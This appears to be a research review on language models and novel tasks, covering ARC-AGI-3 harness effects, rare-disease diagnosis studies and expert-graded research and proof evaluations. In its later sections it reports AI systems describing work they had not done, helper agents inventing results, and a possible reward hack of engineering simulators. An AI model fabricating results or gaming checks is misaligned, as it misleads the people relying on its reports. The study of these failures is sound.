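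The classical planners also need far less computing power. They ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically solved a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips, and Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy. Language models are also not guaranteed to find a plan when one exists, or to produce a valid one. The study counted only plans that passed the validity check, but it did not require the shortest plan. Finding the shortest plan is harder, and classical planners are still clearly ahead on that problem.

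### Games without instructions

A planning prompt states the rules, even when the names are scrambled, whereas the ARC-AGI tests require a model to discover them. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same coloured-grid format as ARC-AGI-1, but Cognizant's small model did much worse on it. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with simple games. The player gets no instructions and has to try actions to learn what they do, guess the goal and reach it. People can solve all the games. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so trying everything at random earns little.

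Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra then scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on one that uses OpenAI's own method for managing the model's memory. OpenAI reported the higher figure in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and wrote that the model had reached the test's ceiling.

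The standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets a model carry written notes from one action to the next, but not its chain of thought. OpenAI had objected to this in July, before Astra's release, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). After each action, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again from its notes and a record of past moves, and once the record grew too long, the harness deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI let the model keep its chain of thought and summarized older material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

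OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support OpenAI's explanation. With OpenAI's memory management, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest setting, which turns extra reasoning off. That is 34 points more than it scored on the standard harness at its highest setting, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. On the games it solved with both harnesses, Astra used about half as many tokens with OpenAI's.

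Both scores are valid, but they are useful for different purposes. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it tests them all the same way. The other is a better guide to what Astra can do in OpenAI's own products. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which is misleading because Sol's score comes from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

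The same model lost 37 points when it could not keep its earlier reasoning, so a hospital or engineering firm that builds poor software around a model may get much worse results than the published ones. Better software can help other models too. Strands Agents, a developer of such software, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its software, against 30.16% on ARC Prize's leaderboard, but the 99.95% is the developer's own figure.

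Astra's results are strong evidence that a language model can handle some novel tasks. With OpenAI's harness at the highest setting, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize, which set this baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, had expected people to remain more efficient. The evidence is limited because only the individual games are new. The format and 25 sample games are public, so developers can train their models on similar games.

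The games are also closed, meaning that the player has a fixed set of actions and a definite goal, and deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A player can test whether a switch opens a door by pressing it, and if it works once, it will work again. When the level ends, the player knows that the plan worked.

Open-ended work usually offers none of this. In the Transport tasks, a truck that sets off for London arrives there, but a real dispatcher has to deal with a late ferry, a driver who has worked too many hours and a customer who would rather have half the order today. Nobody has listed all the permitted actions, and two good dispatchers might disagree about whether to disappoint one large customer or three small ones. They may never find out whether the other choice would have been better. ARC Prize accepts that its games do not represent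 this complexity, which is one reason it does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence.

### Can language models reason?

The argument over these tests is partly about what "reason" means. Shojaee and colleagues expect a system that can reason to apply a rule correctly whatever the size of the problem. Long before the current models, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took a related view in *The Algebraic Mind*, arguing that human thinking depends on rules that work for any value of a variable and that the neural networks of the time could not properly represent such rules. The models in the Apple study fell short of this standard, by which someone who has such a rule for the Tower of Hanoi should be able to use it for eight disks as well as for seven.

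The standard may be too strict. A person who writes out 255 moves by hand will probably make a mistake too, and few people would conclude that they can't reason. Lawsen thinks the main question is whether a test can tell "reasoning from typing". Shojaee and colleagues did not test people on the same puzzles. They also excluded programs and other tools because they wanted to test the model's own reasoning, and they compare this to a mathematics exam without a calculator. That is reasonable for studying the model. But an engineer with a long calculation would use a computer, and Lawsen's models could have done the same.

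In 2024, Kambhampati and his colleagues described ordinary language models as "approximate retrievers", which produce plans by recalling similar text. They thought that o1 was a new kind of system, an approximate reasoner, but that it still shouldn't be trusted where mistakes are dangerous, because nothing guaranteed that its plans were right. They recommended using a language model to propose plans and a separate program to check them. In earlier tests, this combination had solved 82% of a set of block-stacking tasks.

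Later results have weakened the first part of this position. It's hard to see how a model could solve 231 new tasks with meaningless names just by recalling similar text, especially tasks whose type it did not recognise. Corrêa and colleagues think the question of whether language models can plan "is settling" and that researchers should now ask what to build with them. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues are more cautious, based on an older model. They describe reasoning models as systems that search for solutions partly at random, with strengths and weaknesses that nobody has mapped well.

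The evidence favours the view that the best models can work out solutions to problems they haven't seen, but only unreliably. A failure on a single puzzle and a high score on a game are both consistent with this view. Kambhampati's point about guarantees still holds. Corrêa and colleagues could discard every faulty plan because they had a program that detected faulty plans, but no such program exists for a treatment plan or a bridge design as a whole.

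## Diagnosis of rare diseases and atypical patients

A diagnosis is easier to check than a treatment plan because a genetic test or biopsy often confirms it eventually. Researchers can give a model the notes from before that test and see whether it names the disease. Medicine also has thousands of rare diseases and rough figures for how common they are, so diagnostic studies are the most direct evidence on how models handle rare cases when mistakes can do harm.

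### Few cases and ordinary symptoms

A disease counts as rare if it affects fewer than one person in 2,000. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, over 7,000 rare diseases together affect more than 300 million people, and patients wait four to eight years on average for a diagnosis. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* notes that most doctors may see only a few such patients in a career. The symptoms also often do little to narrow the search. In *An artificial intelligence framework for end-to-end rare disease phenotyping from clinical notes*, Shyr, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the example of fatigue, which fits many diseases.

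Models also have few examples of rare diseases to learn from. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, collected 49,170 published cases to train a model called RaDaR. These cases covered only 3.5% of the diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million, so the team had GPT-4o write invented cases based on databases that list the signs of each disease and how often they occur.

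In an experiment with a smaller model, the invented patients helped most with diseases that had no real case in the training data, where accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points. The gain was smaller where real cases were plentiful, so the larger training set alone probably doesn't explain it. This is good evidence that a lack of examples causes some of the errors, as it did with Zhao and colleagues' letter puzzles. Even with the invented patients, nearly 2,000 rare diseases are still missing from RaDaR's training data because the databases don't link them to any signs.

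### Why most alarms can be false

Rare diseases are hard to screen for, even with an accurate tool, because few people have them. *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines the outputs of several language models. Its screening tool uses only what a doctor knows at the first visit. It flagged 77.8% of the patients who had a rare disease and cleared 93.5% of those who did not. Of the patients it flagged, 82% had a rare disease.

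That last figure depends on the mix of patients. About 27% of the cases in the dataset were rare diseases, but the group wants to use the tool on every patient at a first visit, where the share would be far lower. If $b$ is the share of patients with a rare disease, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{0.778\,b}{0.778\,b + 0.065\,(1-b)}$$

The 0.065 is the share of other patients whom the tool flags by mistake. The table applies the formula to 10,000 patients.

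| Patients with the disease | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 27% (the dataset) | 2,116 | 473 | 82% |
| 5% | 389 | 618 | 39% |
| 1% | 78 | 644 | 11% |
| 0.05% (one disease at the threshold of "rare") | 4 | 650 | 0.6% |

The rate of undiagnosed rare disease in an ordinary clinic is uncertain, but it's probably nearer 1% than 27%. At 1%, about eight of every nine alarms would be false, and each false alarm could lead to expensive tests and months of worry. The tool might also be less accurate in a clinic than in the study. The study's dataset mixes published case reports with hospital records, and if most of the rare cases came from the reports, a model could identify them partly by how they were written.

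The same arithmetic means that a doctor or a model is usually right to prefer a common diagnosis when the evidence is weak, but it is a mistake to keep that diagnosis after a finding rules it out.

### Exam questions that defeat the habitual answer

Language models do well on ordinary medical exams. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4 on 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination, and the models scored between 95.6% and 97.2%. Two groups altered exam questions or wrote new ones to find out how much of this success depends on familiar patterns.

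Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from a standard multiple-choice test and replaced the correct option (in one question, "Reassurance") with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini from 65 to 54. Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary language model, fell from 55 to 29. The other three models gave 18 to 25 fewer correct answers.

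Bedi and colleagues expect a model that reasons to do equally well on both versions, but the new one may be harder. A model can answer the original question by picking the best option, but to answer the new one it must be confident enough to reject them all. Doctors might find that harder too, but the study did not test any. Even so, it's hard to explain a loss of 26 answers out of 55 this way. Someone who had worked out that the patient only needed reassurance would notice that the option was missing. The two reasoning models lost far fewer answers, which suggests that their training helped.

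*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) tested both doctors and language models on 100 new questions, called mARC-QA. The questions were designed to provoke the Einstellung effect, in which people stick to a familiar method when it no longer works. In one question, a patient takes a blood thinner, which in exam questions often leads to a brain bleed, but this patient has no brain and so cannot have one. Another question involves a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 recommended measuring again on the forehead with a special cuff that doesn't exist.

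Five doctors averaged 66% on the questions Kim and colleagues used, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52% and o1 scored 48%. Kim and colleagues also put each question to a model 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and measured the model's confidence by how often its answers agreed. Even the best models were overconfident, because their answers agreed too often when they were wrong.

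The doctors had trouble as well. On 20 of the 100 questions, most of them were wrong, and DeepSeek-R1 was reliably right on nine of those. Kim and colleagues accept that a doctor is unlikely to meet such questions in practice, so, as with Humanity's First Exam, the scores don't measure error rates in everyday work.

All these models are from early 2025 or before. *MedEinst* (2026) tests for the same effect in somewhat newer models, using cases in which a key finding should change the diagnosis. It sorts the failures of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B into three kinds. In the first, the model never mentioned the key finding. In the second, it mentioned the finding but settled on the most likely disease without properly testing that diagnosis. In the third, seen in more advanced models such as GPT-5, the model invented a biological mechanism to make the finding fit the wrong diagnosis. This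 third kind may be the most dangerous for a doctor who reads the model's explanation, because the explanation addresses the finding.

*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) found that models failed at four kinds of clinical inference even when they had the relevant knowledge. It attributes the failures to the models' architecture and concludes that making the models larger will not be enough. The finding agrees with the results on altered exam questions, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence. Researchers drew similar conclusions about planning, and newer models with much the same design then solved most of the planning tasks.

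### Models, software and doctors on the same diseases

Altered questions test unusual reasoning about mostly ordinary medicine. Studies of rare diseases test the reverse, and their results seem to contradict each other.

The least favourable result for language models comes from *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, *European Journal of Human Genetics*, 2026), which compared seven models with Exomiser, a program that matches a patient's signs against a database of diseases. The 5,213 cases came from published reports and covered 378 genetic diseases. The best language model, o1-preview, ranked the correct disease first in 23.6% of cases, compared with 35.5% for Exomiser. It included the correct disease in its first ten suggestions in 36.8% of cases, compared with 58.5% for Exomiser.

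The journal published the study in February 2026, but o1-preview dates from September 2024. The cases also suited Exomiser, because Reese and colleagues reduced each one to about 16 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of signs and symptoms that Exomiser takes as input. Some of the researchers belong to the initiative that developed Exomiser. However, they gave it no genetic data, which limited its performance. In an earlier study of 4,877 patients with both genetic and phenotype data, Exomiser ranked the correct gene first 82.6% of the time.

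Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, used 4,917 cases of the same kind to compare diagnosis in ten languages. GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) put the correct disease first in 19.9% of cases with English prompts and in 16.9% to 20.6% with prompts in the other nine languages. The study didn't compare models with doctors or diagnostic software, and several of its researchers also worked on the Exomiser comparison, so it doesn't independently confirm that models do badly. About 43% of web pages are in English and 1% in Czech, yet GPT-4o got 18% of the Czech cases right. It could mostly use what it had learned about a disease in one language when working in another, so how often a disease appears across all languages seems to matter more than how often it appears in any one of them.

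Language models look much better when compared with doctors. *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* (Shyr, Cassini and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 90 patients from an American network for people whose illness other doctors could not explain. All 90 eventually got a diagnosis, after a median of 7.6 years. GPT-4o listed the exact disease in 13.3% of cases when given the summary written when the patient joined the network. The network's doctors had diagnosed 5.6% of cases by clinical review.

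These percentages correspond to 12 patients diagnosed by GPT-4o and 5 by the doctors. Shyr and colleagues tested the model's rate as if the doctors' rate were known exactly, although it came from the same small group of patients. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference if GPT-4o's 12 patients included all five whom the doctors had diagnosed, but it could well be the explanation if the two sets of patients didn't overlap.

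*Comparative analysis of large language models on rare disease identification* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a far larger gap between model and doctors. On 152 cases from a Chinese collection, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, reached 78.9% accuracy, and the doctors reached 26.3%.

DeepRare, which its developers described in *Nature* in 2026, is a language model with access to medical literature, records of similar cases and, where available, the patient's genetic data. *AI agents in clinical practice*, a review, gives its accuracy as 70.6% across 3,604 patients and reports that clinicians who checked 50 complex cases agreed with 95.2% of its reasoning. These second-hand figures don't separate patients with genetic data from those without, so the 70.6% isn't directly comparable with Exomiser's 35.5%.

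### Why the results differ

The format of a case can matter more than the choice of model. The RaDaR team tested their model on patient records from several hospitals, first with the full text and then with only a list of standard signs. They also tested DeepRare, which depends on such lists. The table shows how often the correct disease was among the first five suggestions.

| Hospital | RaDaR, full text | RaDaR, list of signs | DeepRare |
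|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Peking Union | 66.9% | 35.1% | 32.2% |
| Xuanwu | 72.6% | 28.6% | 37.1% |
| Xijing | 84.1% | 55.6% | 63.0% |

RaDaR scored 28 to 44 points lower when it had only the list of signs. A list leaves out the order of events, how bad each symptom was and which treatments had already failed, and the program that compiles it makes mistakes. These omissions and errors could explain much of language models' poor results in the Exomiser study. RaDaR's lead over DeepRare looks very large in the first column, but with lists of signs RaDaR did worse at two of the three hospitals. The team was testing a rival system, and it could not fully reproduce DeepRare because one of its tools was unavailable and its developers had released only part of its case library.

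Results also depend on how answers are scored. Reese and colleagues counted the first suggestion, Shyr and colleagues accepted the disease anywhere in the model's lists, and the RaDaR team mostly counted the first five. Human judges also disagree about which answers are close enough. In earlier work, two judges scoring GPT-4's answers to 80 published case studies gave the same score only 66% of the time. Reese and colleagues avoided this problem by using software to match each answer to a standard list of diseases, but the software could not match about one answer in twenty.

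The patients also differ. Other doctors had already failed to diagnose those in the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, so a low score was to be expected. Published cases may be easier, especially if the model's training data included the report. Hospital records that were never public are a better test, and RaDaR did well on those.

Finally, a language model can beat an unaided doctor and lose to a specialised program on the same case, because programs such as Exomiser have a database of thousands of diseases, more than most doctors can remember. Newer models may have caught up with the software, but the evidence is mixed. RaDaR named the correct disease among its first five suggestions in 48.2% of Reese and colleagues' cases, and its developers report that this was better than Exomiser. In the original study, however, Exomiser reached 46.3% with three suggestions and 58.5% with ten, so the comparison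 depends heavily on the scoring. On another set of cases, the older program LIRICAL put the correct disease first more often than any language model tested.

### Doctors with a model beside them

The RaDaR team also ran a randomised trial, reported in June 2026, with 84 doctors from 28 Chinese hospitals. Each doctor diagnosed five real patients with rare diseases from notes that stopped before the diagnosis or any decisive test. The doctors first used only their own knowledge. Then half could search the internet, and the other half could search the internet and use RaDaR.

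Without help, the two groups of doctors got 11.5% and 13.3% of cases right. Searching the internet raised the first group to 28.0%, and RaDaR raised the second to 49.4%, a difference of 21 points (95% confidence interval 11 to 32). The doctors with RaDaR took no longer. Only 76 doctors finished, 40 with search alone and 36 with RaDaR. If each group started with 42, the RaDaR group would still be ahead by 42% to 31% even if its dropouts had got every case wrong and the other group's dropouts had got every case right.

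The doctors also rated their confidence. Those in the RaDaR group were highly confident in 65.9% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27.1% in the search group. That works out to 60 high-confidence errors in 180 cases with RaDaR and 39 in 200 with search. RaDaR reduced errors overall from 72 to 51 per 100 cases, but raised high-confidence errors from about 20 to 33.

A confident doctor may start treatment when an unsure one would probably order another test or ask a colleague. Whether RaDaR would do more good than harm therefore depends on what doctors do after a wrong diagnosis, which the trial did not measure. The RaDaR team treat the result as a warning and call for safeguards against overconfidence.

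The search group was not allowed to use any language model, so the trial doesn't show that a specialised model helps doctors more than an ordinary chatbot would. Every patient in the trial had a rare disease, and the doctors probably expected this because the enrolment survey had asked about rare-disease diagnosis. In a clinic, doctors would first have to suspect a rare disease, and RaDaR would also make suggestions for the many patients who have common conditions.

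### Diagnosis as the facts arrive

A doctor rarely starts with all the facts of a case. The patient gives a vague account at the first visit, and the doctor lists several possible diseases (a differential diagnosis), chooses tests and revises the list when the results come back. Diagnosis is more open-ended than an exam question because several lists and next steps may be reasonable.

The *RareLens* study imitates this by releasing each case in stages. On 8,567 cases, GPT-5 ranked the correct disease first 57.1% of the time with information from the first visit, and 81.0% of the time once it also had laboratory results and scans. The combined system reached 65.5% and 88.4%. These figures are much higher than o1-preview's 23.6%, but GPT-5 is a much newer model and the cases here include a written history as well as signs.

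The improvement at the second stage shows that models can make good use of new facts, but not that they would have ordered the tests that revealed them. Doctors chose those tests, often because they already suspected something, so an unusual test in the file is itself a clue to the diagnosis. Doctors also write most case reports after they know the diagnosis, so even the description of the first visit may emphasize details that turned out to matter.

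At the first visit, different models also produced very different lists for the same patient. Together they suggested an average of 26.7 diseases per case, and two models' lists of five typically shared fewer than two. Some disagreement is reasonable when there is little information about the patient, but a doctor who asks only one model can't tell from its five suggestions that another model would have offered mostly different ones.

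Predicting what would happen to the patient was even harder, although the models already had the diagnosis and treatment. They had to predict the overall outcome, how well the patient would function and how severe the symptoms would be. No single model got all three right in more than 28.3% of cases, and the combined system did so in 33.9%.

RaDaR's developers tested a similar situation with the records of 113 patients who had visited one of two hospitals several times before anyone suspected the right disease. They gave RaDaR the notes one visit at a time and let it list up to ten diseases. In 61% of cases, it listed the right disease before the doctors had recorded any suspicion of it. The average lead across all patients was 1.9 months. In 13% of cases, RaDaR never listed the right disease. New scans and procedures, such as biopsies, were the only kind of added information clearly associated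 with the right disease appearing on a list that had lacked it.

All 113 patients turned out to have a rare disease, so the evaluation could not show whether RaDaR suggests rare diseases too readily. To judge how useful its earlier suggestions are, the developers would also have to run it on patients with common illnesses and count the unnecessary tests it would have prompted.

### Patients who describe their own symptoms

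In all these studies, a professional wrote the description. Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health also used patients' descriptions of themselves. According to Inside Precision Medicine, they tested ten models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 63 genetic conditions such as cystic fibrosis and Marfan syndrome. They used textbook descriptions, versions in everyday language and accounts written by patients at the institutes' hospital.

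NHGRI's *Leading AI models struggle to identify genetic conditions from patient-written descriptions* reports that the models did well on textbook descriptions but significantly worse on patients' own accounts. A textbook lists the few signs that distinguish a disease, whereas a patient may begin with whatever hurts most, leave out an odd-shaped chest because it has always been like that, and use a word such as "dizzy" for several different sensations.

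The study dates from 2024, and newer models probably handle everyday language better. They can also ask questions that might reveal the missing sign, but they can't use it if neither they nor the patient mentions it. The study also didn't follow people through a conversation to see whether they understood the answer, believed it or went to a doctor. A high score on doctors' case notes is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot is safe for patients to use at home.

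### From a correct diagnosis to a healthier patient

One patient in the RaDaR records had lived for 16 years with an overgrowth of fatty tissue on the left side of the body, and genetic tests on blood had found nothing. Given the notes from the first visit, RaDaR suggested a group of conditions caused by mutations in the PIK3CA gene. The doctors didn't consider this until the fourth visit, and a soft tissue test supported it several months after the first visit. Blood tests often miss such mutations because only some of the body's cells carry them.

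The early suggestion would have helped only if a doctor had noticed it among the others, taken it seriously and ordered a test on tissue instead of blood. It would also have required a treatment that works better when started a few months sooner. An exam question covers only the first part of this process, since someone has already chosen the relevant facts and written the options. A score of 97% is therefore not evidence that patients would live longer, though a failure on an altered question is a useful warning.

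Case reports and hospital records are closer to clinical practice because the patients are real. They can show whether a model might have named the disease sooner, but not whether anyone would have acted on its diagnosis. The RaDaR trial showed that doctors do change their diagnoses in response to a model, but it didn't measure the effect on tests, treatment or patients' health.

Jaech and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reanalysis of Unsolved Rare Disease Genomes Increases Diagnostic Yield*, studied patients who still had no diagnosis. A language model read the doctors' notes and a filtered list of each patient's genetic variants and proposed explanations, which experts then judged. *The Independent* reported that 18 children received diagnoses. A diagnosis can end years of searching, though how much it improves a child's health depends on the disease.

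To measure outcomes directly, researchers would have to randomise patients or clinics, include people with common illnesses and count complications and unnecessary tests as well as diagnoses. If one patient in 100 has an undiagnosed rare disease, a trial of 10,000 people would include only about 100 such patients, spread over dozens of diseases. The RaDaR team think that a trial in routine care could take years, by which time doctors would probably be using a different model.

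## Research and engineering work judged by experts

Someone has to judge whether a research paper is worth publishing or a machine is well designed, because no test can settle these questions the way a genetic test can settle a diagnosis. Judging the work can take an expert days, so studies of such work are small, and their results depend heavily on who or what does the grading.

### Ways to grade work without an answer key

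In blind grading, experts judge work without knowing who or what produced it, and their verdicts vary a lot. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The two figures are consistent if the conference accepts about one paper in four.

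A developer can exploit this randomness by submitting many papers and reporting only the acceptances. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, submitting 20 such papers gives an 88% chance that at least one is accepted.

Testers can also give a model a question whose answer people have found but not yet published. The model can't look up the answer, and the people who found it can judge the model's work in detail. But they may prefer their own approach, and they usually know that a machine did the work.

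For engineering designs, a simulator can replace expert judges. *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) introduced EngDesign, a test covering nine fields, including structures, robotics and analog circuits. Simulation software tests whether each design works, so a convincing description alone gets no credit. But a simulator only checks what its makers included, so a bracket might hold its load in the simulation even though no mechanic could reach the bolts. A model that can run the simulator many times might also find a design that passes only because of an error in the software, which is a form of reward hacking.

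Because experts are scarce, many researchers use language models as graders. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared three cheap models with experts on 435 model-written proofs of competition problems. The experts passed only 94 of the proofs, so a grader that failed every one would have agreed with them 78% of the time. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

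$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The grader that fails everything scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The three models scored between 0.61 and 0.73. By majority vote, they accepted 98 proofs, 21 of them wrong, and rejected 17 correct ones. Requiring all three to agree cut the wrong acceptances to 7 but raised the number of correct proofs rejected to 39.

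The model that agreed best with experts on an earlier collection of proofs did worst on this one, so it's hard to know in advance which grader to trust. More advanced work may be even harder to grade. *QEDBench* (2026), a test of university-level proofs, reports that the usual ways of grading with a model correlate poorly with expert judgment.

### Two research papers that the experts rejected

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents can do machine-learning research, using one question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works on tables no longer matches the data it was built for.

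An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, and access to a computer and the web. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission, from 1 ("strong reject") to 6 ("strong accept"). The paper on personas got 2 and the one on tables got 1.

The agents did well at the engineering, which here means software and experiments, not physical design. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The researchers stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, since 9 of the 11 who had made a prediction expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The graders thought the agents'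 first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

The agents began to struggle when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. They tested the hypotheses mostly on small sets of artificial or hand-picked data, which provided little evidence for or against them. In the personas project, the agent had planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours but settled on the first after five hours. In the other project, the agent abandoned all six of its approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one in the remaining days.

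It then concluded that no signal from inside the model could help, based only on a few that had not worked. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap" and compared it to proving a general claim by example.

The agents also made poor use of warnings. Each could ask a second copy of the model to review its drafts, and over fifteen rounds these reviews never recommended acceptance. They raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, including the hand-picked data. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. When an outside reviewing tool gave a more favorable verdict, both agents gave it too much weight. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit by running onto a tenth page, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

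Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness to check whether the model or its harness had caused the earlier failure. The agent did better this time, finding a real dataset whose data had changed. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test its best one properly. It did not produce a new contribution either.

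Two case studies are too few to establish a success rate, since an agent that could answer three quarters of such questions would still fail on both about 6% of the time. The logs are better evidence than the number of failures, because similar mistakes appeared in both main runs, two earlier trial runs and the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol. They support the conclusion that these agents could do the practical work of a project and still make poor decisions about its direction.

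These results don't show that agents would fail at less ambitious questions, or that newer models make the same mistakes. Some conditions were also hard on the agents. The human authors had spent months on their papers, while the agents had to produce a paper even if they had found nothing. The graders also knew that a machine had written the agents' papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they published the reviews so that others can judge.

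A larger study from Carnegie Mellon University covers newer models but relies on weaker grading. Ten scientists from US national laboratories set 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science, and nine systems wrote a paper on each. According to Inc. Russia, none of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions. About 114 failed a scientific integrity check, most often because they described work the system had not done. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of the 21 papers that passed this check, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote six and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote four.

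GPT-6 Astra was both the judge in that study and one of the nine systems. Scientists agreed with its verdicts on quality only about two thirds of the time, so the exact counts are uncertain. Some of the false reports may be preventable. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiments, helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was told to check their work, caught all five.

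### Mathematical problems set in advance

Mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof is right, though checking it may take them days. First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, uses problems that its contributors have solved but not published. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted the first ten problems in February and kept the answers encrypted for a short time.

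Anyone could try the ten First Proof problems, and *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes OpenAI's attempts at all of them with an internal model. The organisers did not grade the attempts or control how much people helped, and several submissions seemed to come from week-long exchanges between people and a model, according to Scientific American. That round therefore has no reliable count of successes and failures.

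In the second round, in June, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran four systems themselves on ten new problems (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Thirty experts graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them, and at least two experts graded each solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor repairs. Repairing a mathematical error counted as minor if the expert would trust a competent mathematician to do it without a second check.

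Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Two more had at least one solution that might be fixed with a lot of work, and no system made substantial progress on the remaining problem. These totals count the best of four systems on each problem, so they overstate what most of the systems could do alone. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five problems, and ProofCouncil, an academic harness that mainly calls the same model many times, solved seven.

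The third round, in October, penalised wrong answers. Scores ran from −1 to 1, an unanswered problem scored 0, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct. This discourages guessing, as does the grading that Kalai and colleagues proposed. The table combines the models listed in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) with the scores in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

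| System | Main model | Correct | Not correct | Declined |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with others | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The five systems together had 50 chances to solve a problem. They succeeded 23 times, failed 22 times and declined five times. Only Siege, which Anthropic supplied, declined any problems. Three other systems each submitted wrong proofs for at least three problems, despite the penalty.

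Ten problems are too few to rank similar systems with confidence. A system that solves 7 out of 10 could plausibly have a true success rate from 35% to 93%. Still, every problem had a correct solution from at least one system, and First Proof (2026) reports that both ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model solved two more problems than in June. ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run and GPT-6 Astra cost $36, so two extra solutions required about 50 times as much money. MerLean solved fewer problems than Astra did alone, so a harness does not always help.

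The choice of problems also affects the scores. Before the June round, the contributors tried their problems on several models for up to 30 minutes each, and the organisers dropped two problems that the literature already answered or nearly answered. None of those models solved any of the ten remaining problems, so the set is harder than the typical small questions that come up in research. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead tests models on a random sample of mathematicians' conjectures.

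Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, built a test from problems that nobody had solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the test's 68 conjectures, all posed or studied by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom picked them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. It has one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68.

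By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from an unreleased OpenAI model, so the score of two out of 68 reflects one model on one budget, not a limit on what language models can do. Epoch's fixed list has the advantage of counting every failure. OpenAI announced solutions to 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had tried, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that the company did not publish data on the problems its model couldn't solve.

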